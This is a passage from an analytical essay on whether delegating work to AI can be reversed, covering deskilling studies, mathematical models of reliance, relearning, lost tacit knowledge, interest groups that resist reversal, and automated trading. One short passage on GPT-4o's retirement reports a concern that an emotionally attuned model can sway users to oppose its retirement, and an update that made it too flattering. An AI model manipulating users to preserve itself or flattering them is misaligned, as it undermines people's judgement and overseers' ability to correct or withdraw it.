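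A newer trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

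| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' final results were almost the same as their first ones. They had neither learned from the software nor lost skill because of it. But some did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, too few to reveal a modest change.

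Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when software marked the polyps. If the Polish doctors had merely got used to looking around less, they could probably recover quickly.

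Another explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the software, so they had little chance to become dependent on it. It did not improve their results even while they used it, and some found its sound signal disturbing.

Longer exposure has not produced a clear loss either. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 commentary, describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues of more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study covered a single centre, and the team included developers of the software. Doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide some loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence so far suggests that AI can make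 experienced doctors worse at working without it, but gives little reason to think the effect is large or lasting.

### What newcomers don't learn

The evidence that AI can interfere with learning is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned people to use it or go without. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and held back the answer, and a control group had only their books and notes.

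During practice, the students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, and those with the hints scored 127% higher. All of them then took an exam without AI. The students who had used the hints did about as well as the control group, but those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower. Many students had used the ordinary chatbot to get answers, and they did not realise that they had learned less.

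Relying on AI at work can also keep adults from learning new skills. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a programming library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the developers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it 67%. The AI group finished slightly faster, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors, a skill people need to supervise code written by AI. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things scored much higher than those who let it write the code.

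Both experiments tested people soon after the work, so they don't show whether the gap lasts. They also suggest an easy remedy, since people learned well when the AI gave hints or they asked it for explanations. Neither study provides much evidence on whether the loss could be reversed. The students' teachers still knew mathematics, and any student could study the material again. Poor learning becomes much harder to correct if it affects a whole generation and the people who could have taught them retire.

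### A model of skill and reliance

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, show mathematically how someone could slide into dependence without ever choosing to. Their model follows one person who does many similar tasks. Let *s* be the person's skill, from 0 to 1, *a* the skill of the AI, and *p* the share of tasks the person delegates. Both *s* and *p* change over time:

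change in *s* = *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) − *Δ* × *p* × *s*]

change in *p* = *κ* × *p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

In the equation for skill, the term (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) represents learning, which is greater when people do more tasks themselves and have more left to learn. The term *Δ* × *p* × *s* represents forgetting, which is greater when people delegate more and have more skill to lose. *Δ* sets the strength of forgetting compared with learning, and the factor *s*(1 − *s*) keeps skill between 0 and 1.

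In the equation for delegation, (1 − *s*)² measures how badly the person does the task and (1 − *a*)² measures how badly the AI does it. The person delegates more when the AI does better than they do and less when it does worse, and *κ* sets how fast they adjust.

In the model, a person ends up in one of two stable states, either with full skill and delegating nothing or with no skill and delegating everything. Which one they reach depends on their starting skill and how much they delegate at first. For a given AI, a person who starts with more skill can delegate a larger share without becoming dependent.

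The boundary is easiest to calculate when the person and the AI are equally skilled. The person then has no reason to change how much they delegate, so the outcome depends on whether they learn faster than they forget. Suppose both have a skill of 0.5 and *Δ* is 2.

- If the person delegates 30% of tasks, learning is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and forgetting is 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30. Skill rises, the person starts to outperform the AI, and they delegate less.
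- If the person delegates 40%, learning is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and forgetting is 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40. Skill falls, the AI now looks better, and they delegate more.

The tipping point is one third. In general it is (1 − *a*) / (1 − *a* + *Δa*). If the person and the AI both have a skill of 0.8, the tipping point is 0.2 / (0.2 + 1.6), or about 11%. Experts have much more skill to lose than to gain, so an expert working with an equally good AI can become dependent by delegating only one task in nine.

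These percentages depend heavily on *Δ*, and Huang and Vishnoi have not calibrated the model to real people. Their only example of estimating its values uses invented data. The table shows the tipping point for a person as skilled as the AI:

| Strength of forgetting (*Δ*) | Both have skill 0.5 | Both have skill 0.8 | Both have skill 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 11% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 10% |
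| 0.1 | 91% | 71% | 34% |

If people forget slowly, as the Norwegian results suggest, even experts could delegate a lot. But in every row of the table, better AI lowers the tipping point.

The model also shows how a decline can begin after a period of improvement. Suppose a beginner has a skill of 0.4, uses an AI with a skill of 0.5 and delegates 30% of tasks, with *Δ* = 2 and *κ* = 3. At first the beginner's work improves, partly because the AI does some of it, and their own skill rises to about 0.43. But they keep delegating more because the AI is still better than they are. Once they delegate about 40% of tasks, their skill starts to fall, and it never recovers. Testing them early on would suggest that the AI was helping them learn.

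The trap arises in the model only because people adjust the share of work they delegate. If that share is fixed, skill settles at the same level wherever it starts. With *Δ* = 2 and 20% of work delegated, that level is two thirds. An employer could therefore avoid the trap by deciding how much work its staff do themselves, though their skill would still settle below its maximum.

Some assumptions in Huang and Vishnoi's model are pessimistic. In the model, a person who delegates everything eventually loses all their skill, which is probably too harsh for someone who worked as a loan officer for twenty years. When Huang and Vishnoi let people learn by studying the AI's answers, people can still end up dependent on it, but they keep some skill. Other assumptions are optimistic. People in the model return to doing the work themselves as soon as they do it better than the AI, but a bank may keep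 the software because it is cheaper.

### The claimed threshold of 0.85

*The enrichment paradox* puts a number on how good AI has to be before people lose their skills. In the notation used above, its equations are:

change in *s* = *α*(*s* + 0.01)(1 − *s*)(1 − *p*) − *β* × *s* × *p*

change in *p* = *γ* × *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *s*) + *δ* × *p*²(1 − *p*)

*α* is the speed of learning and *β* the speed of forgetting. *γ* sets how strongly people respond when AI is better than they are, and *δ* sets how strongly they copy others who delegate. The 0.01 lets someone with no skill start learning again, though very slowly.

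The researchers simulated 100 people with these equations, adding occasional AI failures. When AI capability was below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. At a capability of 0.85, average skill was 0.59, and at 0.90 it was 0.16. Skill fell most steeply at about 0.85, which the researchers call the critical threshold. This threshold ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 when they changed the model's parameter values.

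To compare real AI with the threshold, the researchers divided AI scores on four tests, including medical and bar exams, by the scores of human experts. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023 and later models averaged 0.94 to 0.96, so by this measure AI passed the threshold years ago. The researchers accept that such tests may overstate what AI can do in real work. They also say that the threshold is a hypothesis that follows from the equations and that nobody has observed it.

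The evidence for the speed of forgetting is weak. The researchers estimated it for four fields, each from a single published decline, using the formula *β* = −ln(1 − decline) / time. For the Polish doctors, a 21% decline over 12 weeks gives −ln(0.79) / 12, or about 0.02 a week. A formula with one unknown will fit any single number exactly, so the fit does not test the model, as the researchers admit.

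The estimate for doctors also leads to implausible results. If doctors forgot at 0.02 a week and learned nothing from the work they still did themselves, their detection rate would fall from 28.4% to about 10% after a year and to just over 1% after three. Okumura and colleagues found no decline over three years. The same formula gives a speed of forgetting close to zero when applied to the Norwegian trial.

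Two of the other estimates measure forgetting poorly or not at all. The 17% gap among Bastani and colleagues' students is between groups who were learning the material, so it mostly shows what some students failed to learn. For pilots, the researchers treat a 38% failure rate in a simulator as a 38% loss of skill, and they cite a different paper by Casner, about mind-wandering in pilots. The fourth estimate, for spatial memory among GPS users, rests on a correlation.

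The researchers also fitted the model to 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption to represent delegation. The model fit the scores closely with only three adjustable parameters. But internet adoption is a very rough measure of how much mathematics students hand over to machines, and schools changed in many other ways over those two decades. The researchers say the data are consistent with their model but cannot establish cause.

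This fit matters for reversal because the researchers claim that a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Solving the equation with the fitted learning speed of 0.013 a year shows that people who started with no skill and delegated nothing would need about 460 years to reach a skill of 0.8. Children learn school mathematics in about twelve years, so the fitted value probably describes how slowly national averages change and is little help in estimating how long people would need to relearn something.

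The results on practice are more useful, though less encouraging than they sound. With an AI capability of 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more skill than having no requirement, but average skill was still only 0.31, compared with 0.16. Keeping average skill above 0.5 took a 40% requirement. In a version with two skills, people who spent all the time they saved on the other skill gained a little overall, until AI became good at that one too.

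### Relearning an old skill

People who have learned something once usually relearn it faster. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported memorising lists of meaningless syllables and relearning them later. After a month he could recite very little, but relearning a list took him about a fifth less time than learning it the first time. A former loan officer who seems to have forgotten the job may still be much quicker to train than a beginner.

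How much of a skill remains depends on the skill. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), by the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues, combined the results of 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, people performed on average about 1.4 standard deviations worse than at the end of training, a large loss. Physical skills lasted better than mental ones, which fits what Casner and colleagues found among pilots. Judging loans is mostly a mental skill, so loan officers may lose it fairly quickly.

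Huang and Vishnoi's equations suggest that a person who stops all delegation can recover from even an almost complete loss of skill. To reach a skill of 0.8, they need 4.4 units of time if they start at 0.5, 7.5 if they start at 0.1, and 10 if they start at 0.01. Starting with a fiftieth of the skill therefore takes a little over twice as long. The model's unit of time is not defined, so it could be a week or a year.

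Keeping people practising is harder. While they are less skilled than the AI, they do worse work alone, so those free to choose will start delegating again. Someone, such as an employer or regulator, has to limit delegation until the skill returns and accept worse work in the meantime. The tipping point still applies after that, so a person whose skill has recovered to 0.8, working with an equally good AI, will lose it again if they delegate more than 11% of tasks.

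### When nobody teaches the skill any more

In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn celestial navigation, which is finding a ship's position by measuring the angles of the sun and stars. Satellite navigation (GPS) had made the skill seem unnecessary. The academy began teaching it again in 2015 because an enemy might jam GPS signals or attack the system's computers.

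The US Navy resumed teaching celestial navigation fairly easily. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, and international rules still required merchant officers to know it. The yearly tables of star positions had stayed in print, and the principles are in textbooks. Midshipmen needed only a few hours of class time to learn the basics, and the Navy could order them to attend. But the Navy kept GPS and rebuilt the skill only as a backup, which is much less than returning the task to people. Midshipmen would also need more than a few hours of theory to become experienced navigators.

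The United States struggled to resume making Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, produced it from 1975 to 1989 and then closed. Around 2000 the government decided to refurbish an old type of warhead and needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency in charge had kept few records of the process, and that nearly all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The difficulties added nearly $70 million to the cost and delayed the work by about a year.

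Better records would not have prevented every problem. According to an account from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, also from 2009, engineers built a new plant and followed the old process, but the material did not come out right. They eventually discovered that the process had depended on an impurity in one of the original ingredients, and that modern cleaning removed it. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known this, so they could not have written it down or told anyone.

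In 1995, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could in a sense be "uninvented" if countries stopped designing them and training designers. Their article, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, is based partly on interviews with weapons designers. Tacit knowledge is what people know but have not put into words, and may be unable to, such as a designer's sense of whether a computer calculation can be trusted. Designers pass it on by working together for years, and MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that it would die out if that work stopped.

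MacKenzie and Spinardi supported their argument about tacit knowledge with the history of how the bomb spread. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies, and Britain had scientists who had worked on the American bomb, yet both took longer to build one than the United States had. Shortages of money and materials and the damage of the war also slowed them down, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi claimed that reinvention would take much more than reading the old documents, not that it would be impossible.

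The skills behind most tasks that firms now delegate to AI are easier to rebuild than those needed to make a nuclear weapon. Banks have manuals for assessing loans, and universities teach accounting. But a loan officer's sense that a borrower's figures look too good is partly tacit, and a manual will not teach it. Bank records may even be misleading if officers had unrecorded reasons for trusting the borrowers who repaid.

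### What a return needs

The number of people who can still teach a skill largely determines how fast it can return. Suppose a country needs 10,000 loan officers, that training one takes two years, and that each new officer can then train others. The table shows roughly how long it would take to reach 10,000:

| Officers left at the start | Each trains one person at a time | Each trains four people at a time |
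|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.6 years | 3.7 years |
| 50 | 15.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 5 | 21.9 years | 9.4 years |

A bank that keeps officers for one application in twenty corresponds to the top row. Cutting this reserve from 500 to 50 saves little money but adds three to seven years to the return. The last few practitioners are worth far more than the work they currently do, and a bank that looks only at their cost per application will dismiss them. Some election authorities kept using paper ballots alongside voting machines, which preserved both the method and the knowledge of the people who used it.

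The figures depend on the remaining officers living long enough and being willing to teach. Floor traders kept their skills for some years after computers took over their markets, but each year fewer of them could pass those skills on. If the youngest remaining officer is 60, the government has perhaps five or ten years to start a course, even if the officers would keep the skill for longer.

Records can replace some of the teachers, especially when the skill follows clear rules, as celestial navigation does. Bastani and colleagues tested an AI tutor whose hints let students practise far more successfully without hurting their exam results, and a similar tutor might let each officer train more people. But an AI trained on records of a bank's old decisions could teach only what those records contain.

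Somebody also has to want the skill enough to pay for it during the years when the new officers are worse than the software. The government needed Fogbank for its warheads and kept paying until the engineers succeeded. The Navy can order midshipmen to learn whatever it thinks they may need. But a bank has to persuade students to enter a profession it has already abolished once. If they expect the software to return within six years, the 60,000 training will still not be worth it to them. A government that wanted the officers back would probably have to pay for the training itself or guarantee the jobs for longer than the training takes to pay off.

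## Beneficiaries who resist reversal

A government that offered to pay for training new loan officers might still face opposition from banks, software companies, and borrowers who like getting an answer in seconds. Groups like these often keep an arrangement in place even when everyone else loses more from it than they gain. Economists and political scientists explained how such groups succeed long before AI.

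### Small groups with a lot to lose

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake usually organises better than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a tax break is worth 10 million a year to each of five companies, and ten million taxpayers cover it by paying 5 a year each. If a campaign to keep the tax break costs 4 million, any one of the companies would gain by funding it alone. A campaign to repeal it might also cost 4 million, only 0.40 per taxpayer, but every taxpayer benefits from repeal whether or not they contributed, so most will wait for someone else to pay.

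Olson thought that large groups organise mainly when they can force members to contribute or offer them something outsiders can't get. A trade union can force workers to contribute if everyone in a factory has to join, and a motoring club sells its members breakdown cover.

Delegation to AI often spreads losses over many people. If a bank's software wrongly refuses one sound applicant in a hundred, the bank knows how much the software saves, but the refused applicants don't know each other and may not know that the refusal was a mistake. The loan officers who lose their jobs have much more at stake, but they soon move to different employers, and their union loses them as members when the department closes.

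### Policies that create their own supporters

In *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that policies can create the groups that defend them. He wrote that policies do this by giving people resources and incentives to act politically, and by providing information and cues that affect how people interpret politics.

Social Security, the American public pension created in 1935, shows how beneficiaries can make a policy hard to reverse. Today's workers pay for today's pensions, so a government that replaced Social Security with private savings would make one generation pay twice, for its parents' pensions and for its own. The pensions also gave millions of older people a shared interest and enough income to have time for politics.

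*Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics* (Pierson, 2000) applies the idea of increasing returns to politics, where some courses of action can become "almost impossible to reverse". One reason is that a campaign for change is worth joining only if enough others join. Another is that laws bind people who would rather leave. Customers can leave a bank whose software treats them badly, but taxpayers can't switch to another tax office. People in power can also change the rules to stay there, and politics has no measure like profit and loss for identifying what is failing.

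A policy can also create opponents. Britain's poll tax, a flat charge on nearly every adult, came into force in England in 1990 and provoked riots and mass refusal to pay. The government replaced it in 1993.

### The transitional gains trap

Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, asked why many government programmes that seem designed to help an industry leave the people in it no better off. Suppose a city limits the number of taxis, and each licence raises its owner's income by 10,000 a year. Buyers who want a 10% return will pay 100,000 for a licence. Someone who got theirs free when the scheme began gains 100,000 by selling it. The buyer earns 10,000 a year on their 100,000, no better than they could do elsewhere, but loses the whole 100,000 if the city abolishes the limit.

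The people who fight hardest to keep the scheme may therefore never have gained from it. The city could compensate them, but this would use up most of the benefit of ending the scheme. Suppose the limit costs passengers 12,000 a year per licence in higher fares and missed journeys. If the city borrows 100,000 at 10% to buy out each owner, it pays 10,000 a year in interest, and the public gains 2,000 a year.

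*Should Taxi Medallion Owners Be Compensated?*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that owners have a weaker claim to compensation than it seems, because the price they paid already reflected the risk of deregulation. In its example, buyers who thought the city had a 5% chance of abolishing the limit on medallions each year would pay only about $67,000 for one. They would then earn 15% a year for as long as the limit lasted, with the extra 5% compensating them for the risk.

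The trap can form around delegation too. If a bank saves 10 million a year by closing its loan department, the total value of its shares might rise by 100 million. Anyone who buys shares afterwards, such as a pension fund, earns only an ordinary return, but would lose money if a law made the bank reopen the department. Share prices rise when investors start to expect the saving, so delegation can have these defenders before it happens.

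### Removing fossil-fuel subsidies

American tax breaks for oil producers fit Olson's theory well. Since 1913, companies have been able to deduct much of the cost of drilling a well immediately instead of over the life of the well. President Obama proposed ending this and similar tax breaks in every budget he sent to Congress, but Congress never agreed. In March 2012 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to advance a bill that would have ended several tax breaks for the five largest oil companies, short of the 60 votes it needed.

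Petrol subsidies fit the theory less well because they give millions of people a small benefit each. In January 2012 Nigeria ended its petrol subsidy, and the official price rose from 65 naira a litre to about 140. Unions called a general strike, and about two weeks after the increase the government cut the price to 97 naira. Even a large and scattered group can defend a benefit when all its members lose it at once and know who removed it.

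Governments have had more success withdrawing benefits when they compensated the people who lost them. In May 1998 Indonesia raised fuel prices during a financial crisis, and President Suharto resigned that month after widespread riots. In October 2005 a later government more than doubled fuel prices on average, but it gave cash to over 15 million poor households and stayed in office. The government still set fuel prices, however, so the subsidy grew again when oil became more expensive.

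Germany permanently ended a subsidy by paying the people who benefited from it. German hard coal cost far more than imported coal, and the state had covered the difference for decades. In 2007 the government, the mining company and the miners' union agreed to end the subsidy in 2018. Many miners retired early, and the last mine closed on schedule.

### How taxi licences lost their value

New York sold its first taxi licences, called medallions, for $10 each in 1937, according to the Reason Foundation's *The Social Cost of Taxi Regulation*. The price eventually reached $1.2 million, as The Troy Messenger's *The unintended consequences of Uber* reports, and by then most owners had bought their medallions from someone else. Kay (2004) concluded in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* that the harm done by restrictive licensing systems is "usually irreversible".

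New York's taxi medallion system was collapsing, though no legislature had voted to abolish it. Uber began operating in the city in 2011, using cars licensed under the rules for vehicles that passengers book in advance. Those rules did not limit the number of cars. Medallion owners kept the exclusive right to pick up people who hailed a taxi in most of Manhattan, but by 2021 medallions were selling for less than a tenth of their peak price.

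The owners did organise. The city capped the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018, and in 2021, after taxi drivers went on hunger strike, it agreed to guarantee part of their restructured debts. By then the medallions had lost most of their value.

So Kay was right that voters and politicians would find the system hard to undo, but wrong that it would last. But the way it ended offers little hope to anyone who wants people to take tasks back from machines. Uber, which broke the taxi owners' hold, extended delegation by using software to do the dispatcher's work and set fares. To undermine the banks' software in the same way, a new lender with human officers would have to offer borrowers something they valued more than a fast, cheap decision.

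### Who defends AI

AI developers and their investors have the most obvious interest in the continued use of AI, and in 2025 some of them started to spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund that favors light national rules for AI, launched that August. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year, though its main committee reported $50.3 million in its filing, according to HR NEWS (2026), *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. Its donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, a rival fund that favors stricter rules, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News (2026), *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

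NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections and Public First more than $63 million. Of the congressional candidates they supported, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 won, as did 10 of Public First's 17. These results are weak evidence of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats.

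The most expensive contest was the congressional primary of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but then supported state AI rules that the fund's donors oppose.

Neither fund wanted people to take tasks back from AI. Both promote AI and are backed mostly by technology money, but they disagree about how governments should regulate AI. Their spending is therefore evidence of a fight over correction, with developers on both sides. Nobody has yet seen how the developers would respond to a serious proposal for revocation, which would threaten all their sales.

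Firms that have cut staff because of AI also have an interest in keeping it, but they are few so far, only 2% in the Census Bureau's survey. They have little need to lobby while no law requires them to rehire. The managers who ordered the cuts may resist reversing them because that would mean admitting a mistake.

Users with no financial interest in AI sometimes defend it. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's default model, for most users. Many of them protested on the social network X, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the protest. About 13% described relying on the model for work, and 27% expressed an emotional attachment to it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence about the protesters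 than about users in general.

Attachment of this kind could make a harmful system harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's concern that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence its users to oppose its retirement. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, which was much less contentious than its later removal of the model.

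The protests delayed GPT-4o's retirement by only six months. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models now offered more warmth and control over style. Free users had not been able to choose it, so the share among those who could was probably higher. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from the campaign between August 2025 and March 2026. Despite the campaign, this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

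OpenAI could do so because it alone controlled the model and most users had already moved to a newer one. The protesters were also defending one AI model against another. If a government withdrew chatbots altogether, users would have nothing similar to switch to, and far more of them would have a reason to protest.

### Who organises against it

People who lose from AI can organise too. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for saying little about conflict between these people and AI's beneficiaries. He imagines "anti-AI radicals" who have lost their jobs or autonomy opposing an "AI-loyalist" bloc of AI companies, their workers and suppliers, and other people whose income depends on AI. He thinks today's displaced workers may be better able to organise than those of earlier periods, because many are highly skilled professionals.

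Jedlička presents these blocs as plausible but does not claim they already exist. He calls the outcome of a major conflict between them indeterminate and warns that a suppressed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades.

In 2026 some of the most prominent calls for restraint came from people he would probably count as loyalists. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

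OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but only about 10% of Anthropic's employees and 3% of OpenAI's had signed it, according to a rough count cited in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Employees also affected the industry's political spending. Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million, but NDTV Profit reports that he backed out after the fund's campaign against Bores angered many of OpenAI's staff.

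Residents near planned data centres have won more concrete restrictions. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures and supported new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports campaigners' claim that technology companies and their allies had outspent them by about 100 to 1.

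Olson's theory helps explain why the residents could organise. A data centre's noise, water use and electricity demand fall heavily on one area, where neighbours can meet and campaign, while its computing serves customers in many places. The developers also have a lot at stake, but they can often build elsewhere.

Many of the new limits are narrow. Some apply only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts, or last only 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. According to the National Law Review, approved sites are becoming more valuable because new ones are harder to build. Anyone who buys an approved site at the higher price will lose money if the town later lifts its limits, so opponents of data centres may be setting up a transitional gains trap of their own. They can also make their decisions hard to reverse by law. One Kansas measure places a ten-year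 ban on the data centres that use the most water, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

These limits do not return any tasks to people. A bank in one of these towns can still rent computing from a data centre in another state. If enough towns restrict building, AI may become more expensive, which would slow further delegation but probably reverse little of what has already happened.

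### What decides the outcome

In the disputes over oil taxes and data centres, the side that could win by blocking a decision had a large advantage. A town can stop a data centre by refusing the developer permission, but a bank needs no new permission to keep using its software, so opponents would have to pass a law. In the United States, both houses of Congress would have to pass it, and the president could veto it. After the November elections, a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Defenders of delegation could therefore block such a law with a minority of senators, even though two thirds of voters told an exit poll that AI will do society more harm than good.

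Public opinion can still make the beneficiaries' money less useful. HR NEWS, citing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two largest networks of AI political funds spent $50.7 million in the primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. The networks cut back sharply as it became clear how voters felt about AI and data centres.

Governments can also weaken resistance by compensating those who lose from a reversal, as Germany and Indonesia did. This is easier when the losers are a limited group, such as a country's remaining miners. If most firms had reorganised their work around AI, the government would have to compensate much of the economy, and probably also pay to train people to take the tasks back.

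Beneficiaries fight reversal harder once it has become expensive. In the earlier example of the loan department, the software saved the bank 2 per application while the department still existed and 25 after it had closed. For a bank with a million applications a year, a law requiring it to keep its officers would have cost 2 million a year, while a law requiring it to bring them back would cost 25 million. The bank would therefore have more than twelve times as much money at stake in opposing the second law. By then, the officers who would have campaigned hardest for the law would no longer work there.

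## Automated trading: faults corrected, delegation kept

In the early 1970s, people on exchange floors made almost every trade in the shares of large American companies. Computer programs now make most of these trades. Automated trading has failed publicly several times, and after each failure investigators looked for the cause and regulators or exchanges changed the rules. Nearly every change was a correction that restrained the programs but left them to do the trading.

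### From the floor to the computer

At the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), a broker with an order used to walk to the post where the share traded. There the broker dealt with other brokers or with the specialist, a trader whose job was to keep an orderly market in that share. Exchanges automated this work one piece at a time:

| Date | What programs took over | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
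| 1976 | The NYSE starts sending small orders to the floor electronically | Specialists carried them out |
| 1980s | Formulas tell large funds when to sell shares and how many | Managers could overrule the formula, and floor traders made the sales |
| 1997 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) launches the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades only electronically | Traders entered orders at screens |
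| 2003 | Software starts publishing the NYSE's best prices | Specialists and brokers still dealt on the floor |
| 2006–07 | The NYSE lets computers match most orders automatically | The floor's share of the exchange's volume fell from 15% to 11% within two months |
| About 2010 | High-frequency traders make half or more of American share trades, by most estimates | Staff wrote the programs and watched over them |

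High-frequency traders are firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and end each day holding very little. They profit mainly from small differences between buying and selling prices.

The NYSE automated partly because its rivals were faster. In January 2005 it handled about 79% of trading in the shares it listed, and a small order took about ten seconds. By October 2009 it handled about 25%, and a small order took less than one second. An SEC rule that took effect in 2007 helped the electronic exchanges, because it required brokers to respect another exchange's best price only if a computer could trade at that price immediately. An exchange that kept trading at human speed would have lost most of its remaining business.

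People have mostly delegated carrying out trades. Many fund managers still decide which companies to own, while programs split the orders into small pieces, find buyers and sellers, and quote prices. Some firms' programs also decide what to buy.

### The crash of 1987

Portfolio insurance was a formula that limited a fund's losses by selling shares as prices fell. In a simple invented example, a fund worth 100 million must never fall below 80 million, and it holds shares worth four times the difference between its current value and that minimum. It starts with 80 million in shares and 20 million in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, its shares are worth 72 million and the whole fund 92 million. The formula now allows only 48 million in shares, so the fund has to sell 24 million. When many funds follow such a formula, their sales push prices down further, which triggers more sales.

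On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by 22.6%. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. It also estimated that the strategy's formulas had called for about $12 billion of sales in the days before the crash but funds had sold less than $4 billion, so other traders could guess that more sales were coming.

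The formulas probably made the fall worse, but they cannot explain all of it. The economist Richard Roll pointed out in 1988 that share prices fell steeply in almost every major market that month, including countries where hardly anyone used computers to trade.

Two responses to this crash came closer to revoking the delegation than any later one. Many funds gave up portfolio insurance, which had failed to protect them because prices fell faster than they could sell. The NYSE also barred some computer-generated orders from its electronic system on days when the Dow moved by more than 50 points, so traders had to take them to the floor by hand. The exchange later replaced this rule with milder curbs, and dropped the last of them in 2007. The circuit breaker, introduced in 1988, has lasted longer. It pauses all trading after a large market fall.

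### Twenty minutes in May 2010

On 6 May 2010 American share indices, already down more than 4% on the day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated this "flash crash" and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that September. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints a summary.

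At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company had once made a sale of similar size using both manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell. This sale took 20 minutes.

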